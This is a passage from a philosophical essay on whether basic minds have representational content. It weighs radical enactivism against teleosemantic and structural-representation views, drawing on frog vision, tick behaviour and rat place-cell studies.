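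Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics gives a principled way to choose. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system was selected for responding to. No frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured that sensitivity. It favoured frogs whose eyes responded to specks, because specks were often food. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. Neander also has to explain why the signal does not represent the light that reaches the eye, since the visual system responds to that too. She answers that the system responds to the speck by responding to the light, and not the other way round.

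On this theory, the frog is not mistaken about the pellet, which is small, dark and moving. It can still make other mistakes. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimus to show what Millikan's approach implies. A mutation enables the kimus to see red, and they like it. Every morning they climb a hill towards something red at the top, and so escape the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley below. The mutation spreads only because it helps them escape. Millikan's theory implies that the kimus' inner state represents the absence of snorfs, although a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorfs to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Neander's theory implies that the state represents red, which is surely more natural. Neander also argues that her kind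 of content fits the science of vision better, because scientists generally hold that the visual system represents an object's surface features before anything deeper, such as whether the object is food.

Neander therefore rejects premise 5, and has a good answer to Fodor. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what makes a state represent one thing rather than another from what makes it a representation at all, and notes that the debate has tended to focus on the first question. Neander's main condition also addresses the first question. Human skin darkens in response to sunlight, and presumably evolved to do so, but no one thinks that a tan represents the sun. Neander's theory doesn't imply that it does, because she limits the theory to representations in sensory systems. Hutto and Myin's challenge is to explain why the states of those systems count as representations.

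### A target without a description

Hutto is willing to assume that biological functions settle what a frog's snapping targets. He argues that this gives us no reason to think the frog represents the target in any particular way, and he quotes Hilary Putnam: "Evolution won't give you more intentionality than you pack into it." Suppose the target is flies. Entomologists call flies Diptera, so the frog also targets Diptera. An explanation by natural selection stays true whichever word we use, just as anyone who shook Orwell's hand also shook Eric Blair's. Beliefs are sensitive to the difference between such descriptions, and Hutto thinks nothing in the frog's evolutionary history could account for that sensitivity.

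Hutto and Myin think that content needs a different kind of norm from the one by which an animal's snap at prey succeeds or fails. We find this norm in people who use language and hold themselves to standards beyond their own responses.

Functions may not single out a target as neatly as this suggests. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin write that the frog's snapping is directed at "flies and flies alone", because eating flies met its ancestors' needs. Raleigh objects that "non-poisonous flies" fits the history just as well, and that the two descriptions differ, since some flies could be poisonous. If a target can be indeterminate in this way, it is hard to see why indeterminacy should rule out content. Karl Bergman argues that teleosemanticists can accept that some representations have indeterminate content, much as many words are vague.

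Hutto's argument holds a theory of content to two criteria, which Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, call a truth-evaluable criterion and an intensionality criterion. They point out that the objection works only if teleosemantics has to meet both and fails to. It is doubtful that teleosemantics has to meet the intensionality criterion. Like the test that Farah passed, that criterion applies only to propositional content, and teleosemanticists generally aim to explain a more modest kind of content, which settles what a state refers to and when it is correct.

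REC's stronger claim depends on whether the frog's signal can be true or accurate. Teleosemanticists have a good argument that it can. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its eye and tongue may both be working perfectly, but there is no food there. This looks very much like a case where the world is not as the signal requires. In the case of the damaged pineal gland, the fault is instead in the gland.

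But lungs can also work perfectly and still fail, for instance in a room without oxygen, and no one calls a breath inaccurate. Some of Millikan's interpreters reply that a condition is part of a signal's content only if it doesn't normally hold when the signal is absent. Oxygen is normally present whether or not an animal is breathing in, and whether or not a frog sees a speck, but food is not always within reach of the frog's tongue. This rule is a reasonable way to exclude the lungs. However, Hutto and Myin could use the same rule to identify the *target* of a response, and then ask what we gain by calling the condition one of accuracy.

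### What content is supposed to explain

William Ramsey makes a similar demand in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). His "job description challenge" requires anyone who posits a representation to explain how it serves as a representation within the system, as well as what gives it its content. For example, the current in a doorbell's wire covaries with a finger on the button, and its function is to ring the bell when someone is at the door. But an electrician who understands the circuit learns nothing more from hearing that the current represents a visitor. Ramsey concludes that many of the representations that cognitive scientists posit fail this test.

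Hutto and Myin make the same complaint about the frog's signal. They think that covariation and a history of selection already explain what the frog does, so content is redundant. Raleigh replies that this sort of argument would make most of science redundant. In principle, one could predict what a pocket calculator will display from the behaviour of its atoms, but it is still useful to say that one part subtracts and another carries the one. Biologists can give good explanations that mention species and chromosomes even if physicists could describe the same events without them. Hutto and Myin don't believe that physics gives the only real explanations, so they need a special reason to think that content is redundant.

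The calculator's numerals get their meaning from people who do arithmetic, so the example doesn't show that frogs have contents of their own. But Raleigh is right that a complete explanation at one level doesn't rule out a useful one at another. Defenders of content still have to say what that useful explanation is.

Nicholas Shea attempts this in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, sets out his conditions in detail. In outline, an internal state represents something when:

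- The system has a "task function", which means that it produces some outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and that it does so because of evolution, learning, the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival, or deliberate design.
- The state stands in a relation to the surroundings that the system can exploit for this task, such as a correlation or the kind of correspondence that a map has.
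- The system processes the state according to an algorithm, and this processing is crucial to performing the task.

The first condition excludes some very simple systems. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes has no task function, because it responds to just one kind of input. If it also closed them when the light changed, it would barely meet the requirement to respond to a range of inputs.

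Shea argues that content explains patterns we would otherwise miss. An animal may detect the same food through many patterns of stimulation and reach it by many movements. If we list these separately, we miss what they have in common, the food itself. Shea thinks we can explain the animal's success by saying that it represented the food correctly, and its failures by saying that it misrepresented something. He therefore rejects premise 5, and also tries to show that content has the explanatory role that premise 6 requires.

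Shea concludes that the frog's signal represents a nutritious flying object, because the signal's correlation with such objects directly explains the frog's survival. The signal also correlates with small, dark, moving things, but that correlation explains its survival only if we add that such things are usually food.

Egan replies that this seems more direct only because Shea has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. The correlations with flies, with dark moving things and with nutritious objects are all real, and the frog exploits them all equally. Even if we prefer the shortest explanation, that preference can't give a frog's brain its content. Shea answers that explanations depend on objective relations in the world. Egan accepts this but says there are too many such relations to single out one content.

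Egan also thinks we can describe the patterns Shea cares about without mentioning content, for example by saying that a certain signal correlates with food and leads to snapping. Shea responds that anyone who says this has conceded everything he wants except the word "representation". Egan denies that the disagreement is only about a word, because Shea claimed that content has an explanatory role, and in her account it has none.

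Shea's view is harder for defenders of REC to dismiss than the doorbell example suggests, because the patterns he describes are real and cognitive scientists need to explain them. For a frog, though, Egan's description seems to be enough. The frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry because the signal occurred when there was no food, and it is hard to say what calling this misrepresentation would add. Content may explain more when a rat plans a route, since many states have to combine before the animal moves.

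### Content as a gloss

Egan develops her own view in *Deflating Mental Representation* (MIT Press, 2025). In a Brains Blog precis of the book, she argues that calling a state a representation does not commit us to any special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content or none. We attribute content because doing so is useful for some purpose, and Egan calls such an attribution a "gloss".

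Egan uses David Marr's theory of vision as an example. Part of the visual system takes in light intensities across an image and computes how quickly they change from point to point. Large changes usually occur at the edges of objects. For Egan, a full scientific explanation describes the computation, the mechanism that carries it out, and the normal connection between its results and edges. She treats the further claim that a state represents an edge as a gloss, which lets scientists count the process as accurate when an edge causes the state and as mistaken when something else does.

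On this view, no single answer about the frog is right. Egan says a theorist might use "fly" when studying the frog's place in its environment, "food" when studying how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" when studying how its prey-catching mechanism works. She therefore agrees with Hutto and Myin that covariation and function don't give the signal a determinate content. But she rejects premise 6, because she thinks scientists can attribute content for practical reasons without any natural fact fixing it. If she is right, neuroscientists aren't confused when they talk about edge detectors.

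Wolfgang, commenting on the precis, objected that Egan can't separate the scientific explanation from the gloss so neatly. Calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, and scientists need some such description before they can decide which correlations matter. Egan replied that scientists do begin with an ability described in terms of what it is about, but that their explanation need not use those terms. This seems right, since a physiologist may begin by asking how we digest food and end with an explanation that mentions only chemical reactions.

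In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander doubts that the view is stable, arguing that it threatens to collapse into dualism, eliminativism, or an ordinary naturalistic theory of content.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects to Egan's argument from indeterminacy on the grounds that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Some attributions of content are clearly worse than others, given how the toad's visual system works and where toads live. Orlandi notes that the same aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. This is a fair criticism of the inference from indeterminacy to the absence of content, but Egan can agree that some attributions are better than others. To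 refute her, a realist would have to show that they are better because the toad's states really have content.

Radical enactivists have tried to use Egan's kind of view to support their own. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if such views are correct, we have reason to think that some forms of cognition are contentless. This is plausible for the frog, whose signal, according to Egan, is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss. But Egan also applies her view to human beliefs. As Orlandi explains, Egan compares saying that someone believes it is raining to saying that an object has a temperature of 20°C. In both cases we use a convenient scheme to pick out a state, without supposing that the state has all the properties of the scheme. Hutto and Myin can't accept this account of human beliefs, because they hold that some of our thoughts really are true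 or false, whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe them that way.

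## How can a creature be directed at something without representing it?

Hutto and Myin think that covariation and biological function can explain directedness but not content. Their account, teleosemiotics, keeps most of Millikan's theory but drops its claims about truth and reference. They use what remains to explain ur-intentionality, the contentless directedness they attribute to basic minds.

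### Signs, responses and targets

A tick makes a convenient example. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, retell the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's description of its life. The tick hangs from a branch until it smells butyric acid, which mammals have on their skin, and then lets go. If it lands on fur, it runs about until it finds warm skin, where it starts to burrow. Teleosemiotics would explain the drop as follows:

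1. Ticks that let go at this smell often landed on a mammal and fed, so they left more descendants than ticks that didn't.
2. The smell covaries with mammals, which makes it a natural sign of them, as smoke is of fire. The tick only has to react to the smell. It doesn't have to work out what the smell means.
3. Dropping spread among ticks because it got them onto mammals. Mammals are therefore the target of the response, although all the tick detects is acid, fur and warmth.
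4. Suppose someone dabs butyric acid on a stone under the branch. The tick drops and goes hungry. Its response has failed to do what it is for, but the tick never represented a mammal as being there, so nothing in it was false.

Soutif and Márquez (2021), in *On Ur-intentionality*, put the last step neatly: "where there is no take, there is no mistake".

The history can fall within a single animal's lifetime. Suppose a dog has learned to run to the kitchen at the sound of a tin opener, because the sound has usually preceded food. On this account, its running now has food as its target, and fails if the tin contains tomatoes. Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno (2024), in *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality*, quote a passage from *Evolving Enactivism* according to which individual learning sets up "new transient norms" of this sort.

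Philosophers have often assumed that directedness and content go together. In 1874, Franz Brentano revived the medieval notion of intentionality and described mental phenomena in terms of "reference to a content, direction toward an object", as if the two were the same. Soutif and Márquez explain that this view seems compelling to anyone who models every mental state on beliefs we can put into sentences. Hutto and Myin start with simpler creatures, and treat directedness as essential to intentionality and content as optional.

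Some failures are harder than the tick's to describe without mentioning accuracy. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, borrow the vision scientist Stephen Palmer's example of a log that looks fit to sit on but is too rotten to bear anyone's weight. They conclude that perceiving what things afford has accuracy conditions. If someone sits down and falls through, Hutto and Myin can say that her action failed. But a walker who glances at the log and carries on has done nothing that could fail, and it is still natural to say that the log looked sounder than it was. Hutto and Myin could reply that seeing the log made her ready to sit on it, and that she would have failed if she had acted on this readiness. The reply is coherent, but a readiness to do something that would succeed only if the log were sound starts to look like a state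 with an accuracy condition.

### The dog's belief

Malcolm's dog barks up a tree that the cat has left, so it seems to have a false belief. Hutto thinks this impression depends on what he calls the Content Requirement, the rule that a belief must have content. If the rule holds, the question of what the dog believes must have an answer.

Hutto argues that nothing could settle what the dog believes. We attribute the belief from a single episode. We could ask a person what she believes, or see how she used the same belief in other reasoning, but nothing else in the dog's behaviour shows that it has the concept of a cat or of a tree. Its belief might be about a cat, or just about something it can chase. The philosopher David Armstrong described the same difficulty in 1973, writing that we want to say that the dog believes something, but "we do not seem able to say what".

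A researcher could narrow the options by observing a dog's behavior. If it barks at cats but stalks squirrels in silence, it evidently tells them apart. For Hutto, though, this would show only that the dog responds differently to two kinds of animal, not that it thinks of either under a description.

He therefore gives up the Content Requirement. In his view, a state counts as a belief if it is directed at some situation and helps guide what a creature does in the right sort of way. The dog's state meets both conditions, since it is directed at the cat's being up the tree and keeps the dog circling the trunk instead of searching the next garden. We can say this without settling how the dog conceives of cats, because on this account it doesn't conceive of them in any particular way.

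But the cat is no longer in the tree, and philosophers introduced content partly to explain how a creature can be directed at a situation that doesn't exist. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, agrees with Hutto and Myin that a creature can be directed at something without representing it. He holds that whole organisms are directed at things, while the mechanisms inside them represent. However, he thinks an organism without representing mechanisms can be directed only at things that exist. On that view, the dog needs a representation if it is directed at the cat's being in the tree.

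Hutto could answer in two ways. One is that the cat still exists elsewhere, and the dog is directed at it but barking in the wrong place. The other is that a response can have a function it never fulfils, just as a bee's flight is for finding nectar even when the meadow has no flowers. The second answer explains how barking could be for keeping prey up a tree when there is no prey. It doesn't explain why the dog's state concerns this cat and this tree, since neither played a part in the evolution of that response. Perhaps the chase explains that, because the dog followed this cat to this tree. If so, biological function accounts for only part of the dog's directedness, and the chase accounts for the rest.

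### When habit and avowal conflict

Hutto applies the same idea to people. Suppose a driver learns that the bridge on her way to work is closed. She tells her family so at breakfast, and means it. Half an hour later she is driving towards the bridge. Hutto takes a survey of opinions about such cases from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Applied to the driver, they are:

- She believes that the bridge is closed, and her habit is not a belief (Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler).
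- She believes that it is open, whatever she says (David Hunter).
- She believes one thing at breakfast and another in the car (Darrell Rowbottom).
- She believes both at once (Brie Gertler).
- She is in between. We should neither say that she believes it is closed nor deny it, but describe in detail how she is disposed to talk, act and react (Schwitzgebel himself).

Gendler reserves the word "belief" for states that change as soon as our overall evidence changes. The driver's steering did not change when she heard the news, so Gendler would attribute it to an alief, which has mixed content. Gendler describes the alief of a frog chasing a pellet roughly as: small round black object ahead, appealing in a food-like way, move tongue towards it. Hutto objects that the frog's having this content then needs to be explained, and he thinks that no theory can explain it. His objection depends on his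 case against teleosemantics, so a reader who accepts Neander's theory, for instance, has no reason to be troubled by it.

Hutto would explain the driver in the same way he explains the person who claims to respect everyone equally but flinches at some faces. The driver has a contentful belief that the bridge is closed and a contentless belief that keeps her on the familiar route. The two beliefs conflict only in what they lead her to do.

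This describes the driver well but is less convincing for another of Schwitzgebel's cases, an implicit racist called Juliet, who sincerely says that people of all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a Black student makes a clever remark. To be surprised, she has to understand the remark and have expectations about who is clever, which she has presumably picked up from a culture that talks about such things. A dog could not be surprised in this way. It is hard to see how an attitude without content could be so selective about what people say.

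Schwitzgebel also objects to treating habit and judgement as separate, because people "often show high intelligence in their habits". Hutto uses this point against those who count only the avowal, or only the habit, as belief. But it also counts against his own sharp division between beliefs with content and beliefs without it.

### Can argument change a contentless belief?

Hutto concludes that argument can't directly change an attitude that has no content. An argument gives someone a reason to drop a belief by showing that it conflicts with other things she accepts, but an attitude without content neither implies anything nor logically conflicts with anything. Hutto says the urgent question is what else could bring such attitudes into line with what people profess. His account of learning suggests practice, so the driver may have to take the other road for a week.

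The prediction is plausible, since accident statistics rarely cure anyone of a fear of flying, but rival theories make it too. Gendler's aliefs have content, and they also often fail to change with the evidence. People who have measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still see one as longer, and a believer in perceptual content can say that the visual system produces its contents independently of what the person knows. A state's resistance to argument is therefore poor evidence that it lacks content.

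A habit that argument did change would be more informative. Hutto cites no experiment on the question, but researchers could run one. They could tell people that an unfamiliar tone means an electric shock is coming, without ever giving them a shock, and measure how much they sweat when they hear it. They could then explain that the tone means a shock only when a red light is on, and that the red light is broken. If the sweating stopped at once, the automatic reaction would seem to depend on the logic of what people had been told.

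Hutto could still say that the explanation changed a contentful belief, which then changed the reaction, so the argument worked only indirectly. The word "directly" makes his claim compatible with this result, but also very difficult to test. The version with practical consequences is that argument has little effect on such attitudes, directly or indirectly, and this does not follow from their having no content.

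### Is this behaviourism?

Behaviourists tried to explain what animals do by present stimuli and past rewards, without mentioning what goes on in the animals' minds. Hutto and Myin sometimes sound similar. They describe organisms as "set up to be set off" by what their surroundings offer, and their passage on learning refers to "selection by consequences", also the title of a 1981 article by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Schlicht and Starzak think the first phrase suggests a rigid link between stimulus and response that is uncharacteristic of people and many other animals. They warn opponents of representation not to fall back into behaviourism.

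Hutto and Myin reject the label "behaviourist". Soutif and Márquez explain that Hutto and Myin's account is partly normative. A record of which stimuli produce which movements isn't enough to identify the movements that were failures. Teleosemiotics lets us identify them because it specifies what each response is for. Hutto and Myin also accept that experience feels a certain way, which strict behaviourists left out of their explanations.

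In *A New, Better BET*, Hutto, Robertson and Kirchhoff (2018) discuss the theory that some emotions, such as fear, are evolved programmes that coordinate bodily changes, facial expression and action. These programmes run automatically, but they argue that we needn't think of them as hardwired and inflexible, or as instructions stored in the brain. The same could be true of basic responses in general, so the phrase "set up to be set off" doesn't commit REC to treating animals' responses as rigid.

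The charge of behaviourism is therefore unfair as it stands, but it raises a real difficulty. Schlicht and Starzak point out that animals often direct their actions at things they can't currently perceive. Scrub jays, for example, hide food and come back for it later. A nut the bird can't see can't trigger its return, so something in the bird must last from the hiding until then. Hutto and Myin can agree that hiding the nut changed the bird's brain while denying that the change represents where the nut is. But they must then explain how the change gets the bird to the right place, and Schlicht and Starzak complain that enactivists mostly say what the brain is not doing.

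### Skill and affordances

Kiverstein and Rietveld also believe in intentionality without content, but they think Hutto and his colleagues have started from the wrong example. They write that even thermostats and missile guidance systems have tendencies to respond to a target, so they prefer to start from skill.

A girl learning to ride a bicycle already knows that people ride bicycles, but at first she can't use the pedals and handlebars on her own. With practice, they come to invite particular movements, and she leans into a corner without thinking about it. Kiverstein and Rietveld call this skilled intentionality, which they define as selective openness to affordances (possibilities for action).

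An animal is usually open to several affordances at once. A rabbit nibbling a carrot is also somewhat ready to run, and when something rustles in the bushes, the carrot matters less and the nearest hole matters much more. Kiverstein and Rietveld object that describing behaviour as a response to a single cue leaves out this shifting readiness, which they explain by a tendency towards an "optimal grip". The rabbit is always more or less out of balance with its surroundings, because it is hungry, tired or in danger, and the affordances that stand out are those that would improve its situation. An animal can also sense how well it is doing. A weaver bird adjusts its work when its hold on the nest material is poor, so the standard it works to is in some sense its own.

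This describes a rabbit much better than "set up to be set off" does, but it may also fit a thermostat, which likewise acts to reduce a departure from equilibrium. Kiverstein and Rietveld would presumably answer that nothing matters to a thermostat, whereas a hungry rabbit may die. Hutto and Myin answer that a thermostat gets its target from its designers, while a tick's comes from the history of ticks.

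Kiverstein and Rietveld accept that the two accounts are compatible, and that Hutto's may fit the tick quite well. Teleosemiotics allows a rabbit to have many targets at once and to learn to rank them. Their complaint is that Hutto and his colleagues say too little about how the rabbit does this.

### How an individual acquires its targets

Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno see a different gap in radical enactivism. They argue that its proponents have concentrated on two of the four questions the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished about any behaviour, namely what it is for and how it evolved. The other two are what triggers it and how it develops in the individual. Evolution may give an animal the equipment for catching things, but it doesn't follow that a particular young animal can direct itself at a moving target. Hutto and Myin mention learning but don't explain in detail how it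 works.

Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno draw on ecological psychology, the tradition that James and Eleanor Gibson founded. According to its theory of direct learning, people get better at a task by attending to more useful patterns in what reaches their senses. Someone learning to catch a ball may rely on its sound or shadow. An expert relies on tau, the size of the ball's image divided by the rate at which that image is growing.

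Tau is useful because it equals the time left before the ball arrives, as long as the ball comes straight at the catcher at a steady speed. Suppose a ball 7 centimetres wide is 20 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second. It takes up an angle of 0.07 ÷ 20 = 0.0035 radians at the catcher's eye, and that angle is growing by 0.07 × 10 ÷ 20² = 0.00175 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives 2 seconds, which is how long the ball will take to cover 20 metres. The ball's width cancels out, so the catcher only has to be sensitive to how quickly the ball's image is expanding relative to the image's size. She doesn't need to know the ball's size, distance or speed.

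Experiments on balancing poles, punching falling balls and intercepting moving objects support the idea that people shift towards more informative variables as they improve. Radical enactivists can welcome this, because tau merely covaries with the time to contact, and a catcher could respond to it without representing anything. But the theory starts with someone who already has a goal, such as catching the ball, and explains how practice leads her to better information for reaching it. It doesn't explain how a creature comes to be directed at anything in the first place, which is what Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno set out to do. They still need something like Hutto and Myin's appeal to inherited functions for that.

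### How things appear to an animal

The account so far leaves out how the target appears to the creature, and Mark Rowlands thinks this makes it incoherent. As Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno report his argument, a frog facing a fly also faces a momentary stage in the fly's life and a collection of undetached fly parts. Its visual mechanism is related in exactly the same way to all three. We can say which of them the frog targets only if we know how the target is presented to the frog. If so, a creature couldn't be directed at an object without the object being presented to it in some way.

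The argument seems to prove too much. A heart that pumps blood also pumps undetached parts of blood, but nobody concludes that blood must appear to the heart in some way. We can tolerate a little vagueness about what the heart is for. Hutto and Myin could accept the same vagueness about the frog, but they would then have to withdraw their claim that it targets "flies and flies alone".

Thompson makes the more modest claim that a mode of presentation is an aspect of a thing that stands out because of what a particular animal can do and cares about. In *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, Kee (2018) notes in Hutto and Myin's defence that they accept much of this. They grant that perception presents things under aspects, and that what surroundings offer has a certain significance for the organism. But Kee objects that they hardly develop these points, and that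 covariation is too thin a notion to develop them with. He argues that an affordance makes sense only as something in a subject's experience, so a theory that redescribes it as a correlation leaves out what it was meant to explain.

Thompson also doubts that an organism's standards come from natural selection. Autopoietic enactivists trace them to how a living thing maintains itself. A bacterium that runs out of sugar is in trouble now, whatever happened to its ancestors. Thompson objects that Hutto and Myin don't consider the arguments for putting self-maintenance first. This is a serious omission, but the autopoietic account has a weakness too. Its defenders say that even bacteria make sense of their worlds, and Kee, who is on their side, thinks this has made the idea of sense-making obscure. He would restrict it to creatures that feel, and begin with the animals most like us.

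Noë believes REC leaves animals with no world at all. If the dog's experience makes no claim about how things are, he argues, then no cat is ever present to the dog, which is a sort of robot that the right stimulus switches on. He also accuses Hutto and Myin of a non sequitur. They infer that things whole animals do, such as tracking another's gaze, have no content because the underlying processes don't manipulate contents. The inference works only if an experience can't be about a sunset unless something in the head represents the sunset, which is an assumption enactivists are supposed to reject.

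Noë is right that a fact about brain processes wouldn't by itself settle what a dog experiences. But Hutto and Myin also raise the Hard Problem of Content, which applies to the activity of a whole animal as much as to a state of its brain. Noë would not feel obliged to solve it. He thinks the kind of explanation we expect from physics and chemistry is not the only way to understand experience, and that we should start from what we already know, which is that the world is present to us and to other animals.

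## Do maps and predictions in the brain show that basic cognition has content?

The strongest scientific case against REC comes from how rats find food. A tick only has to react to a smell, but a rat can run straight to food that it can neither see nor smell, even from a place where it has never started before. The usual explanation is that the rat's brain contains a map. Maps can be inaccurate, so if rats use one, they seem to have the kind of content that REC denies them.

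### How an inner map would work

Hutto and Myin's arguments mostly concern detectors, states whose function is to covary with something. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, instead base their case for content on maps. A structural representation is an inner structure whose parts are related to one another much as the parts of its target are, and which guides action successfully because of this match. Similarly, whether a visitor finds their way with a city map depends on how accurate the map is.

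They mean "because" literally. On the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, changing X and nothing else would change Y. Here X is how closely the inner structure matches the surroundings, and Y is how well the animal does. If the match causes the success, distorting a rat's map should reduce the amount of food the rat finds, in proportion to the distortion. A closer match helps only up to a point, because a map that copied every detail would be too cumbersome to use.

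Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the match between map and world has a causal role beyond that of the map's own structure, because it helps explain whether an animal succeeds, not just what it does. If an experimenter mirror-reversed a rat's inner map of a maze, the rat would turn left where it used to turn right, and miss the food. If the experimenter then mirror-reversed the maze as well, the rat would make the same left turn and find the food. The map's structure explains the left turn, but we need the match between map and maze to explain why the rat finds the food only in the second case.

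Detectors don't depend on this kind of match. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, so the order of its shapes mirrors the order of temperatures. But the thermostat would work just as well if the shape for 33°C looked more like the shape for 17°C than like the shape for 34°C, as long as each shape switched the furnace correctly. Scrambling a map in this way would make it useless. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that when behaviour relies on a detector, the surroundings control it, as when someone who knows a route turns left on seeing the church. A stranger using satellite navigation depends instead on what happens inside the device. An animal with an inner map could likewise use it to plan a journey to somewhere out of sight.

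### Rats that run home

A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire mostly when the rat is in one particular area, called the cell's place field. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski take the rat's internal map to be the pattern of which place cells tend to fire together, since this pattern resembles the layout of the places.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, tested whether place cells also help rats to plan. They trained four rats in a two-by-two-metre arena with 36 identical wells in the floor. Only one well at a time held chocolate milk. After drinking at the "home" well, a rat had to find milk in a randomly chosen well, and while it drank there the experimenters silently refilled the home well. The home well stayed the same throughout a session but changed every day. The rats reached it faster and by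 shorter paths than they reached the random wells, so they must have remembered where it was. The random wells never repeated in the first 19 trials of each day, so each of those runs home started from a new place.

The researchers recorded between 103 and 250 neurons at once in each rat, on two successive days. They first measured how often each cell fired at each position while the rat was running, and then worked backwards from firing to position. Let fᵢ(x) be the usual firing rate of cell i at position x, and nᵢ the number of times the cell fires in a short window of length τ. If the cells fire independently and at random around their usual rates, and every position is equally likely to begin with, the probability of position x is proportional to

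∏ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−τ Σ fᵢ(x)).

In an invented example with two cells and two wells, cell A usually fires 10 times a second at the home well and once a second at a corner well, and cell B does the reverse. In a window of 20 milliseconds, A fires once and B is silent. The two cells' rates add up to 11 at each well, so the exponential term is the same for both wells and cancels out. That leaves A's rates, 10 for the home well and 1 for the corner, so the probability of the home well is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

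When the rats paused, their place cells often fired in rapid sequences, and the decoded positions traced paths across the arena. Pfeiffer and Foster found 2,028 of these sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. Sequences that began while a rat was away from home ended at the home well more often than at any other, and when the home well moved on the second day, the sequences shifted with it. They matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the one it had just taken, even though the rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go. Before a rat went somewhere other than home, the sequences matched the path there. The match with the coming path also held in the first 19 trials, when the rat could not have been replaying an earlier run between the same two wells that day.

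These results are hard to explain by covariation with the rat's current position. A cell whose field is at the home well fires while the rat is sitting a metre away, so this firing would be wrong every time if it were a sign of where the rat is.

One doubt remained. A rat running home is moving towards its goal and may also be thinking about it, so its brain activity could reflect either. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, separated the two by having rats find their way to an unmarked goal on a maze of movable platforms. A rat waited on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rose, then stepped onto one of them, which often meant going sideways or away from the goal. The researchers decoded 137,651 "theta sweeps", sequences of place-cell firing that fit within one cycle of a brain rhythm of 6 to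 12 cycles a second. The sweeps pointed towards the goal more than in the direction the rat was moving or facing, and when the rat moved away from the goal, they ran backwards past the rat.

Sweeps also pointed more consistently at the goal before correct choices than before mistakes, after the researchers allowed for the rat's distance from the goal. This difference is statistically modest and comes from only five rats. The main result is much more secure, and Yu and colleagues found it again when they reanalysed Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings of runs home.

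### Matching without saying anything

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, accept that place-cell activity resembles the rat's surroundings and that this resemblance may help the rat find its way, but they deny that it gives the activity content. People can use the level of the tide to infer the Moon's position, but the tide itself is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

Resemblance alone also can't settle which city a map shows, because a map of Sydney might happen to match the layout of New York to some degree. But the way an animal uses a structure, or the history that produced it, might settle what the structure is for. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto therefore rely instead on the claim that a structure can match its target, and be useful because it matches, without describing the target at all.

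The philosopher Jonny Lee had argued that a system's inner structure has content when it can be in error. If the system corrects itself when that structure fails to match the task, we have reason to say that the structure was inaccurate. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply with the example of a machine that tries one key after another in a lock until it opens. The machine responds to a mismatch between key and lock, but no part of it represents the lock.

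The example shows that a mismatch need not be a misrepresentation, but the machine is not much like the rat. It finds each mismatch by forcing a key against the lock, whereas a rat pausing at a random well has nothing to push against, and its place cells trace the route before it takes a step.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto argue that no one has shown that the brain uses place cells as a map. Such use might be enough to make the cells representations. For the brain to plan with a map, some other part of it would have to compare the possible routes and select one. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded place-cell sequences that ran down first one arm of a maze and then the other while a rat hesitated. They acknowledged that such sequences are not enough for considering options without a mechanism that evaluates them. Newer work has begun to connect the hippocampus with regions that may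 help to set goals. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that place-cell sequences distinguish upcoming destinations while animals are still sitting at the start. This suggests that a goal can shape the sequences, but it doesn't show that anything compares them.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto prefer the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's idea that the early firing is part of the action, not a representation of it. In the same way, a tennis player's backswing is part of her stroke, even though it comes before she hits the ball.

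They are right to be cautious about planning. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a review, describes a task in which the sequences during pauses had little to do with the animal's next choice. The sequences traced places where it had previously found rewards and places it had not visited recently. But this evidence is at least as much of a problem for Gallagher's idea, since firing that is unrelated to what the animal does next can hardly be the start of doing it. The sweeps that Yu and colleagues recorded are also a problem for him, because they pointed at the goal while the rat moved elsewhere. Gallagher could account for the sweeps by counting the whole journey to the goal as one action, but this would not account for sequences about places the rat has no immediate plans to visit.

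### What would content help us to predict?

One way to test REC's interpretation is to ask whether attributing content to place cells lets an experimenter predict anything she couldn't predict otherwise. Suppose she decodes a sequence that runs from a rat's position to the home well, but she has secretly moved the milk. Whether or not she attributes content to the firing, she predicts that the rat will run to the home well and find it empty. If she believes in content, she will say that the rat misrepresented where the milk was. If she accepts REC, she will say that the firing matched a route to the home well, that such firing usually precedes a run along the matching route, and that there was no milk at the end of it.

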